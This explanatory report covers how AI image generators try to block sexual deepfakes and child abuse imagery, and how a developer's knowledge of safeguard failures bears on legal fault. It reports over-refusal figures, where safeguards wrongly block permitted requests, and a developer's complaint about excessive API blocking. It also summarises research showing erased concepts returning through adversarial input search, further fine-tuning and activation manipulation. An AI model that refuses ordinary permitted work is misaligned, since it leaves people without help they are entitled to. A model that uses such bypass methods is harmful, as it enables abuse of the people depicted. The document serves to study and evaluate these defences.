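# Content safeguards in AI image generators: how well they work, and what a developer's knowledge means in law

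## How image generators work and what the law means by fault

An AI image generator makes or edits pictures from a written request, an uploaded picture or both. People use these generators for advertising, illustration and play, but some also use them to make sexual pictures of classmates, colleagues or celebrities, or of children. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a generator from producing or showing prohibited pictures. Safeguards sometimes fail, and developers often know roughly how often because they test them. A company that knew its generator could make such pictures, or knew that its safeguards sometimes failed, may owe damages to the people in the pictures, and under some statutes it may have committed a crime.

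### From request to picture

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a friend on a beach and asks an image generator to turn the sky into a snowstorm. On a hosted service, which runs on the developer's own computers, the photo and the text go to the developer. A model there generates a new picture from them, and the service sends it back. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer has adjusted by training on many pictures and descriptions.

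Image generators work in two main ways, which *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) treats as complementary. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the request, until a picture remains. *UniCanvas* (2026) describes this as refining noise "into meaningful structure". An autoregressive model works more like a chatbot writing a sentence. A component called a tokenizer supplies a fixed vocabulary of small visual units, or tokens. The model predicts which tokens should come next, and software converts the finished sequence into an image. Many recent systems combine the two methods. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes one arrangement, in which a model that understands both text and pictures processes the request and passes its internal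 representation to a diffusion model, which generates the image.

A developer can intervene at four points: training, request, picture and account.

The first comes before any user has typed a word. The developer can leave sexual material out of the training data, or can change the trained weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen kind of content, a technique called concept erasure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes classifiers that screen training data for explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.)

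A prompt filter can check the user's request before the model generates an image, and a model trained to refuse can decline the request without a filter. In Images 2.5, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, separately and together, because a harmless photo and a harmless sentence can combine into a request for a prohibited edit.

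After the system generates an image, an output classifier can inspect it and withhold it. If it does, the user sees no image, even though the system has made one.

The last point at which a developer can intervene is the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company compared every uploaded picture with known child abuse images, using software from the nonprofit Thorn. If a match was confirmed, it rejected the upload, banned the account and reported the matter to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Although a ban does nothing about pictures the user has already obtained, it stops someone who would otherwise keep trying until a request got through.

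### What changes when the user has the weights

Three of those four points exist only when the developer runs the service. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. heise online's *FLUX.2*, a news report on a popular family of such models from the German company Black Forest Labs, notes that users can run them locally and adapt them to their needs. When users run a model locally, the developer doesn't receive their requests or see their pictures, and cannot close a user's account to stop them.

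So the developer has to do most of its work before release. Black Forest Labs (2026) says it filters the training data, working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, and does several rounds of further training to suppress abusive content, both in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded photos. Any other safeguards depend on whoever holds the weights. The chipmaker NVIDIA distributes a smaller version of the model and, on its *FLUX.2-klein-4B* page, tells users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. A business that builds a hosted service on the model may well do so, but someone who downloaded it to make abusive pictures has no reason to.

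A pending prosecution in Wisconsin shows how little the developer can see of what people generate on their own computers. The government alleges that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion on a personal laptop, added software that expanded what it could draw, and generated hundreds of sexual or nude pictures of children. The case began when Meta reported pictures that a user had sent to a minor over Instagram, according to the appeals court's opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Meta could report the pictures because they had passed through its service, but a model's maker has no comparable view of what a laptop generates from downloaded weights.

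### Two categories of prohibited picture

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or generated sexual pictures of a person who did not agree to them. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual, made with software or AI, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The definition expressly includes alterations of authentic pictures. A face or a birthmark is enough to make someone identifiable. Agreeing to the creation of a picture does not count as agreeing to its publication. NCII is the wider category because it also includes crude forgeries that deceive nobody. The Act's main offences concern knowing publication, so making a forgery and keeping it does not by itself violate them.

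CSAM, child sexual abuse material, is the term that American courts increasingly prefer to the statutory "child pornography". The United States Code, under *Definitions for chapter*, includes three kinds of picture:

- pictures whose production involved a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct;
- computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer would take for pictures of a real minor doing so;
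- pictures that someone has created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be doing so.

The second kind has the weakest constitutional footing. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier, broader version that covered any picture that "appears to be" of a minor, reasoning that such a picture "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Congress adopted the present wording the following year. The challengers had not contested the third kind, and the Court did not rule on it, but it remarked that altered photos of real children "implicate the interests of real children". In Anderegg's case, prosecutors concede that the charged pictures show no actual child. In August 2026 the appeals court held, relying partly on the 2002 decision, that the Constitution bars the charge of possessing them at home. Anderegg still faces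 charges, under a statute on obscene depictions, of producing and distributing the pictures and of sending them to a minor.

Editing a photo of a real person therefore differs from inventing a figure, both in law and in the harm done. The edit has a victim as soon as someone sees it, whatever the victim's age. Editing also greatly increases the number of possible victims. A model can draw a celebrity without an upload because its training data contained pictures of that person, but a user can upload a photo of anybody. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok showed this on a large scale in the winter of 2025–26. A classifier also can't determine from a photo whether the person in it has agreed to the edit, so the developer has to refuse all sexual edits of adults or find out about consent in some other way.

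OpenAI made the same distinction in its March 2025 rules. ChatGPT could generate realistic pictures of children who did not exist, subject to the company's other policies, but it had to refuse any request to edit an uploaded photorealistic picture of a child.

### Two ways for a safeguard to be wrong

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of prohibited requests or pictures that it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of permitted ones that it blocks. A developer can bring the miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or the false alarm rate to zero by blocking nothing, so neither rate means much without the other.

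OpenAI's 2025 figures show that stricter safeguards can block more prohibited output but also wrongly refuse more requests. The company replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat its safeguards. With checks on the request and the finished picture, the system produced prohibited output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused in 5.9%. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, prohibited output fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

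Developers sometimes choose to accept more errors of one kind in order to make fewer of another. OpenAI tuned its check for children in uploaded pictures to treat doubtful cases as children. On a test set, the check recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but mislabelled about 22% of the photorealistic adults.

Both rates depend on the test as well as the safeguard. On a different set of requests, written to resemble ordinary use, the same 2025 system missed about 7% and wrongly refused fewer than 1%. The rate also depends on which requests are counted. For the main Images 2.5 model, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of deliberately difficult requests ended with the user seeing a prohibited picture. But for 77% of the difficult requests, the model drew something harmless, so there was no prohibited picture to catch. Of the remaining 23%, nearly 5% ended with a prohibited picture reaching the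 user.

### Degrees of fault

A developer can face a criminal case, a civil case, or both for the same conduct. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, an injured person, or sometimes a public authority, seeks money or a court order and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

How much a developer's state of mind matters depends on the legal rule. The clearest scale for states of mind comes from the *Model Penal Code*, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not itself law. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's drafters addressed it mainly to legislatures, urging them to replace vague old words such as "maliciously" with four defined terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Scott England's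 *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) counts twenty-five states whose provisions on fault show the Code's influence. Congress never adopted it, and the fault required for a federal crime depends on the wording of each statute.

Fernhill, an invented company, releases a hosted image editor. A user uploads a photo of a colleague and gets a sexual picture of that colleague. In this simplified example, the state has made it a crime to cause such a picture to exist. The editor, the user and the picture stay the same throughout.

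Fernhill acts *purposely* if its founders released the editor so that people would make these pictures. In the Code's phrase, its "conscious object" is then to cause the pictures to be made. This is the only version in which Fernhill's aims differ, and not just its knowledge.

Suppose instead that the founders don't want anyone to make such pictures, but their tests put the miss rate at 1% and a trial release drew hundreds of prohibited requests a week. For a result such as this picture, acting *knowingly* means being aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so somebody will almost certainly obtain such a picture. Fernhill still knows nothing of this user or this colleague, and whether such general knowledge is enough depends on what the particular offence requires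 a defendant to know. Prosecutors have less to prove about facts that already exist, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the opposite. Courts reach similar results through the doctrine of wilful blindness.

In the next version of the example, Fernhill does not know the miss rate. An engineer reports that a few sexual edits got through during a hurried trial and that nobody can say how common they would be. Management reads the report and releases the generator on schedule. Management was *reckless* if it consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and if doing so was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have acted. Because the risk must be unjustifiable, there is room to argue about whether Fernhill's reasons for going ahead justified it.

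There may instead be no such report, because nobody at Fernhill thought of the possibility or tested for it. Fernhill is then *negligent* if it should have been aware of the risk. Under the Code, negligence is criminal only if it is a gross departure from reasonable care, while an ordinary departure is enough for a civil claim.

Finally, suppose Fernhill tested for months, hired outsiders to attack the editor and fixed what they found, but the user succeeded through a weakness that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. Fernhill has none of the four kinds of fault, so it is liable only under a rule of strict liability, which requires no fault. Under the Code, such rules apply mainly to minor offences called violations, and to other statutes where the legislature plainly intended them. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* likewise requires one of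 the four kinds of fault for a conviction for murder, a felony or a misdemeanor, but may require none for a violation. Civil law applies strict liability more readily, especially to defective products.

Fernhill itself can be the defendant, since "person" in the Code includes a corporation where relevant. A prosecutor can prove more fault than the offence requires, so proof that Fernhill knew also satisfies a law that requires only recklessness. If a law specifies no kind of fault, the Code normally requires at least recklessness. If it specifies one kind but not which parts of the offence that kind applies to, it applies to every part, unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. England finds that this last rule has caused problems in the state courts. For an offence of "knowingly" making an intimate picture of someone without consent, the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant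 knew both about the picture and that consent was missing.

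## Keeping content out of the model: training data and concept erasure

Training-data filtering and concept erasure both make the model itself less able to generate prohibited images, whatever the user asks for.

### Filtering the training data

Training sets can contain billions of pictures, too many to check by hand, so developers use a classifier that scores each picture, usually between 0 and 1, on how likely it is to be sexually explicit. The developer chooses a threshold and drops every picture that scores above it. If a holiday photo of swimmers scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.1 removes it and a threshold of 0.98 keeps it. A low threshold lets little explicit material through, but it also discards many harmless pictures of people.

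For CSAM, developers can also compare pictures with lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from pictures. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of abuse images they have already identified. Exact matching cannot find an image that is not yet on a list.

Removing every illegal picture from the training data would still not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of giraffes and pictures of bicycles, but never the two together, may still be able to draw a giraffe on a bicycle. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine those too, even if its training data contained no CSAM. Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping children out of any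 training set that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

To find out how well this would work, Creţu and colleagues first compared more than twenty automated ways of detecting children. The best one, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. In a training set of billions of pictures, it would miss millions that show children.

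The researchers then trained image generators from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons they could not test for CSAM, so they measured how readily each model drew a child wearing glasses. The filter made this harder, but a user of a filtered model still needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of getting such a picture, a success rate of about 22% per attempt. The children drawn by the filtered models also looked older, about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. One of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playgrounds in its training data had children in them.

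This experiment removed only half of the combination, since people wearing glasses stayed in the training data. A developer that also removes explicit material should make the prohibited combination harder to produce, but a test with glasses can't show how much harder. But Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect less in commercial models, because the filter misses more pictures in a larger training set and the model can learn from them.

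### CSAM in LAION-5B

The best-known failure of data filtering involves LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with their captions. The nonprofit LAION compiled it for research. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, helped fund it, according to 404 Media, and trained its models on parts of it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to CSAM. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes four ways of searching: exact hashes; Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which also recognises altered copies; a search for pictures similar to those already found; and classifiers. The researchers did not look at abuse images themselves. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed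 them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008.

That is about one link in 5.8 million. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group still thought the images were probably affecting what models could produce, and that using them repeated the abuse of real victims, some of whom appeared many times. The harm to victims does not depend on what the models learned, but the images' effect on output is harder to establish, because a model can produce CSAM by combining other material and nobody has shown how much these images added.

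LAION had filtered the list before publishing it, but the filtering missed the links. 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders knew CSAM might get into their datasets. After Thiel's report, LAION withdrew the list and urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it. In August 2024 it released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says that it compared the old list with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. It calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of known images that people could still have reached, because many of the links were probably dead.

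LAION concluded that classifiers alone were not reliable enough and that anyone building a dataset from the web should also use hash lists. By its own figures, though, the overwhelming majority of the matches had scored above 0.99 on its classifier for explicit content, so even a lenient threshold would have excluded them. Ninety-two of the images that Thiel identified scored below 0.95, and only a stricter threshold or a hash list would have caught those.

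### How Stable Diffusion's filter changed

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its training data as weakly curated, with a substantial amount of explicit material. The model came with a licence and a filter that checked finished images, but anyone with the weights could switch the filter off. People soon built modified versions that were effective at producing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

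OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 four months earlier, after filtering explicit material from the training data, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII at scale. That difference can't all be attributed to the data filter, because OpenAI also kept the weights private, checked requests and generated images, and could suspend users.

Stability AI's next model is a better comparison because it also had open weights. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company removed every picture that scored above 0.1 on LAION's classifier from the training data, a threshold described as "conservative" in the model card on Microsoft's cloud service. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, argued that an open model should not combine explicit content with images of children. He also acknowledged that users could train the model further.

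The filter reduced nudity but did not eliminate it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 requests, taken from a collection designed to draw out inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's.

Many users disliked the new version. It was worse at drawing people because the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains. It was also harder to get pictures of celebrities or imitations of particular artists, but Fortune (2022) reported that this was due to how the model processed text, not the filter.

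In December Stability AI released version 2.1, made by further training version 2.0 on less strictly filtered data. The model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the new threshold as 0.98, so the filter now removed only pictures that the classifier rated as almost certainly explicit. The company said the looser filter still removed adult content and produced fewer false alarms. Kamachee and colleagues found that the version 2 models were used less for explicit content than version 1. The filter may explain some of that difference, but people who wanted better portraits, celebrities or artists' styles also had reasons to stay with version 1.

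### Erasing a concept after training

Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took about 150,000 hours of processor time. Concept erasure takes far less because it alters an existing model. Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, a method that needs only the name of a concept to erase it, not pictures of it.

Each time a diffusion model removes some noise, it first estimates what the noise is. The researchers make two copies of the model and leave one unchanged. They train the other so that, when the request is the concept c, its noise estimate comes as close as possible to this target:

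e(x) − k[e(x,c) − e(x)]

Here x is the unfinished picture, e(x) is the original model's noise estimate when there is no request, and e(x,c) is its estimate when the request is c, for example "nudity". The difference in square brackets isolates the effect of the request, which steers the picture towards nudity. Image generators normally add a multiple of this difference to follow a request more closely. In this method, the minus sign reverses the steering, and k sets how strong the reversal is.

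For example, the original model might estimate the noise in one value of the picture as 0.50 without a request and 0.58 with the request "nudity", a difference of 0.08. With k = 1, the target is 0.50 − 0.08, or 0.42. With k = 3, it is 0.26. If k were 0, the target would be 0.50, and the model would respond as if the user had asked for nothing.

Gandikota and colleagues derived the formula from the probability they wanted the edited model to give each picture, which is proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)ᵏ. Here P(x) is how likely the original model was to draw the picture, and P(c|x) is how likely the picture is to show the concept. If two pictures were equally likely before the edit, and one has a 90% chance of counting as nudity and the other a 1% chance, then with k = 1 the first becomes ninety times less likely than the second. Bayes' rule and some calculus turn this goal into the target for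 the noise estimate.

The researchers trained different weights depending on the concept they wanted to erase. Changing only the weights that link the picture to the words of the request works well for an artist's style, which users usually ask for by name. A request can produce nudity without mentioning it, so for nudity they changed the other weights, which affect the picture whatever the user typed.

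With k = 1, the number of pictures showing exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for version 2.0. Higher values of k removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary things. The researchers measured this by requesting objects such as churches and golf balls and checking how often a classifier recognised them.

| Strength (k) | Reduction in nudity | Fall in recognition of ordinary objects |
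|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising k from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity but did almost five times as much damage to ordinary pictures.

### Whether the concept is gone

Most results from later tests are evidence against Gandikota and colleagues' belief that erasure was permanent and that it would be safe to give people the edited weights.

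A model that no longer draws dogs on request may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may still have the ability but draw something else when the request mentions dogs. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these removal and avoidance, and note that the pictures may look the same in both cases. They applied seven erasure methods to ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. With ordinary requests, the erased concept appeared in fewer than 5% of pictures with every method. When they ran an automated search for inputs that would bring the concept back, it appeared in 0.6% of pictures for the most resistant method and 71% for the least resistant. For the two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion they tested, the figures were 32% and 66%.

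The resistant methods did more harm to other pictures. After the method with the 0.6% rate was applied, a classifier recognised 52% of the unrelated things the model drew, compared with 75% for the method with the 71% rate. Resistance to one test also did not guarantee resistance to another. With a method called STEREO, the automated search brought the concept back in about 6% of pictures, but a different test brought it back in 21%. A developer that has run only one kind of test therefore has weak evidence that the concept is gone.

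*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that compares five erasure methods, found that they also struggled with ordinary requests that implied the concept without naming it. The methods damaged similar concepts too. Models had trouble drawing motorbikes after bicycles were erased, for example. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that erasing "vehicle" should also stop a model from drawing cars, and that tests using only the word "vehicle" will not show whether it does.

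Newer methods may do less damage to ordinary pictures. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing up to 100 celebrities from a model with very little effect on other pictures. When the same method erased a single kind of object, recognition of the other kinds fell by only 0.01%. Erasing nudity may do more damage, because its boundaries are much less clear than those of celebrities and objects, and it overlaps with swimwear, medicine and art.

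In the most recent audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six erasure methods on objects, styles, copyrighted content and nudity. They identified patterns of internal activity that accompanied a concept in the original model and had weakened in the edited one, then strengthened them again without changing the weights or the prompt. Some erased concepts returned, although most styles and copyrighted concepts did so only to a limited extent. Because the patterns came from the original model, the audit shows that an edited model can still turn them into pictures, but not that a user could get the same result through prompts alone.

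### Who holds the weights

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further (fine-tuning), and this can restore erased content, even unintentionally. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited model on pictures of other celebrities. When they used the erasure method Erased Stable Diffusion, a classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of the pictures meant to show them before the further training and 95% after it. A business that downloaded an edited model and trained it on portraits of its own staff might bring back erased faces in the same way.

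One of the seven methods they tested, UCE, largely withstood further training, with recognition rising only from 0.1% to 0.4%. It was much less effective on a set of requests for violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, where 65% of the pictures were still unsafe after erasure and 67% after further training. UCE was also the method with the 71% rate in Lu and colleagues' search, so a method can withstand further training and still be vulnerable in other ways. Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model, in which some of the erased concept always returns if the new training moves the weights even partly in the directions that the erasure altered.

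Data filtering is no more durable. When Creţu and colleagues trained their filtered models further on pictures of children, the models needed at most one more attempt than unfiltered ones to draw a child wearing glasses. Filtering also made no significant difference once the researchers had adapted a model to draw a particular child. They then simulated a perfect filter by choosing a Pokémon character that did not exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No request they tried produced the character, but after further training on pictures of it, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 attempts. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection when the developer keeps the weights and none when it releases them.

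Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic about open models, arguing that safeguards which only add effort still reduce harm. The two views are partly compatible, because Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person can do, while the amount of abuse also depends on how many people will make the effort. But one person can do the further training and share the resulting model with thousands of others, who then need no skill. Wan, a family of open-weight video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example. Its developers say they filtered all inappropriate content from the training data. Yet *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexualised AI content on the forum 4chan, found that Wan accounted for 61% of the videos of celebrities and 71% of the videos of other people.

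Users of a hosted service cannot alter the model's weights, so filtering and erasure stay as effective as they were at release. The exception is a service that lets customers train the model further, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o. Such a company has to control what customers train on, but it can refuse their data or replace the model. A developer that has released its weights can add stronger safeguards only to its next model, and people who want to make prohibited pictures can keep using the old one. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that many older models, trained on data that was not filtered for CSAM, are still easy to obtain.

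## Checking the request: prompt filters and refusal training

On a hosted service, the developer can use a prompt filter or refusal training to stop a prohibited request before generation starts, even if the model could draw the picture.

### Blocklists

The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist, a list of words and phrases that software looks for in each request. It is fast and cheap to run, and the developer can always tell why it blocked something. But it matches words regardless of their meaning. A list that includes "naked" blocks a request for a naked mole-rat but allows a description of nudity that uses none of the listed words.

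Blocklists work better for names. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that users of a trial version generated about 3,500 images containing public figures, and that the model sometimes drew public figures nobody had named. OpenAI then extended its blocklist and added other safeguards. In later tests, requests that named a public figure produced no pictures of one, according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. Requests that only implied a public figure produced a picture of one 0.7% of the time. ChatGPT declined 33.8% of those requests and an output classifier stopped 29.0%. A blocklist could not have caught them because they contained no name to match.

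A list of names also helps little once the rule becomes more specific. In March 2025 OpenAI stopped trying to keep all public figures out of its pictures. Adult public figures could appear unless they opted out, but sexual pictures of them remained prohibited. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*). A filter applying this rule has to distinguish a portrait of a senator from a sexual picture of the same senator.

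### Classifiers that score a message

A text classifier is a model trained on messages that people have labelled as permitted or prohibited. It outputs a probability that a new message is prohibited, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. The classifier works with a numerical representation of the whole message, so it can recognise a prohibited request that contains no forbidden word.

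OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that scores each message in 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures its accuracy in each category by moving the threshold from very strict to very lenient and averaging the share of flags that were correct. A perfect classifier would score 1. This one scored 0.950 for sexual text, 0.872 for sexual text involving minors and 0.637 for threatening harassment, so a developer can't assume that a classifier is equally accurate in every category.

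*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image safeguards, points out that classifiers often do badly on kinds of content missing from their training data and adapt poorly when the developer changes its policy. A classifier that receives one message at a time also lacks context. Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of a cat and then writes "now make it look realistic". The second message doesn't indicate what the picture shows, so nobody could judge it without the first.

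### Models that apply a written policy

A newer kind of filter is a language model that receives the developer's policy, written in ordinary language, together with the content to judge. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, by xinli95, explains that this content can be one message or a whole conversation. The model can therefore read "make it look realistic" alongside the messages before it. To change the policy, the developer edits the text and does not have to train a new classifier. The wording matters a great deal, though, because a policy of just "no sexual pictures" doesn't specify whether to block a medical diagram or a Renaissance nude.

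OpenAI uses a model of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, for image generation. The company trained it by having it label content under a policy and rewarding consistent judgments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. In October 2025 OpenAI released two text-only open-weight models based on it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model judged a text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. Safety Reasoner was correct for 52.2% of the texts and the larger open-weight model for 46.3%. This scoring gives lower figures than scoring each policy separately would. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of six unrelated policies would get all six right only 0.9⁶,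 or 53%, of the time.

Still, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model reasoning from a policy. Reasoning is also slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner will review. This saves money, but if the fast classifier misses something, the slower model never reviews it.

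### Rewriting the request

A service can also change a request instead of blocking it. ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before sending them to the image generator DALL·E 3, leaving out the names of public figures and describing branded objects in general terms. A request for a particular senator in a kayak might have produced an image of an unnamed politician in a kayak.

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) proposes two automatic versions of this. One uses a text classifier to find the risky parts of a prompt and changes them. The other keeps the user's words and adds an ending that steers the model towards a safe picture. Neither changes the image model's weights.

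Rewriting prompts can also spoil permitted requests. OpenAI found that it could change a prompt's meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to non-human things. Users may not realise that a safeguard caused the mistake, because they receive a picture rather than a refusal. If the user has uploaded a photo of someone, removing that person's name from the prompt doesn't remove their face from the photo.

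### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline prohibited requests. Developers usually start with examples that pair prohibited requests with a refusal or a safe alternative, and permitted requests on similar subjects with ordinary help. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to new requests, a person or another model grades its decisions, and further training makes behaviour that was graded highly more common. The grader has to mark down unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

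In ChatGPT, the chat model decides whether to call the image generator, so the generator never receives a request that the chat model refuses. Park (2024), an OpenAI policy executive, told U.S. senators in a letter about nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) that the company trains its models to refuse a wide range of prohibited requests and bans erotic content across its tools.

A model can also learn to answer a prohibited request with something harmless. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn prohibited requests into safe ones, a method it calls Safe Completions. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the two modes on the same deliberately difficult requests. Before any pictures were blocked, 22.0% of the instant mode's pictures broke OpenAI's policy, compared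 with 6.7% of the thinking mode's. OpenAI attributes the difference to Safe Completions.

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model trained to refuse may decline a request one time and accept it the next.

### Different routes to the same generator

A chat model can refuse only the requests it receives. Many people use OpenAI's image models through other companies' apps, which send requests over a programming interface, or API. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes two APIs. With the Responses API, a chat model receives the request and calls the image generator. With the Image API, the app sends the request straight to the image model, so no chat model can refuse it.

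OpenAI filters prompts and finished pictures on both routes, but the business that builds the app can choose a less restrictive "low" setting. It can also add its own checks. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes these businesses responsible for ensuring their users comply with the law.

The protection the chat model adds varies with who is asking. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its refusals cut prohibited output by just over a third on outside testers' requests, but only from 7.1% to 6.8% on requests resembling ordinary use.

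A model's API can be stricter than its consumer app. In *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API blocked requests that ChatGPT accepted, even on the low setting. This is only one complaint, but it is a reason not to assume that testing ChatGPT will predict how an app built on the same model behaves. A company's products can also differ from each other, as Grok did between the social network X and its standalone app.

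### Checks on uploaded photos

When a user uploads a photo, the service has to check the picture as well as the text. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known abuse images. It also uses hashes from Take It Down, a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for people worried about sexual pictures taken of them before they turned 18. (The service is separate from the Act of the same name.) OpenAI applied these hashes to uploads across all its products in 2024, although Park told the senators that customers who met strict conditions could be exempt.

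OpenAI also runs a classifier made by Thorn on uploads to find new abuse images, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. There is little public evidence about how well such classifiers work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous results. A business that relied only on OpenAI's free moderation tool would not have this check, because the tool can flag a picture as sexual but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

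The service then has to check whether the photo shows a real person and, if so, whether that person is a child. OpenAI tested its 2025 check on nearly 4,000 pictures, including drawings and other non-photorealistic images. It recognised 99% of the photorealistic people, and 80% of the pictures it labelled as photorealistic children did show them. More than a quarter of the test pictures showed such children, so if children are rarer in the photos people upload, a larger share of those labels will be wrong. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no newer figures.

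OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, forbids users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The system cannot verify consent, so for most edits the rule depends on the user's honesty.

When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. This avoided the question of consent, but it also prevented people from using photos of willing friends. By March 2026, users could upload such photos after declaring that everyone in them had agreed, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). This requirement may make honest users reconsider, but anyone willing to make NCII can make a false declaration.

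Sora also had a feature called characters, which let people record their own face and voice, decide who could use them, and withdraw permission later. This is much better evidence of consent, but it works only for people who have signed up, and a stranger in an uploaded photo usually has not. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026.

### Two edits of the same photo

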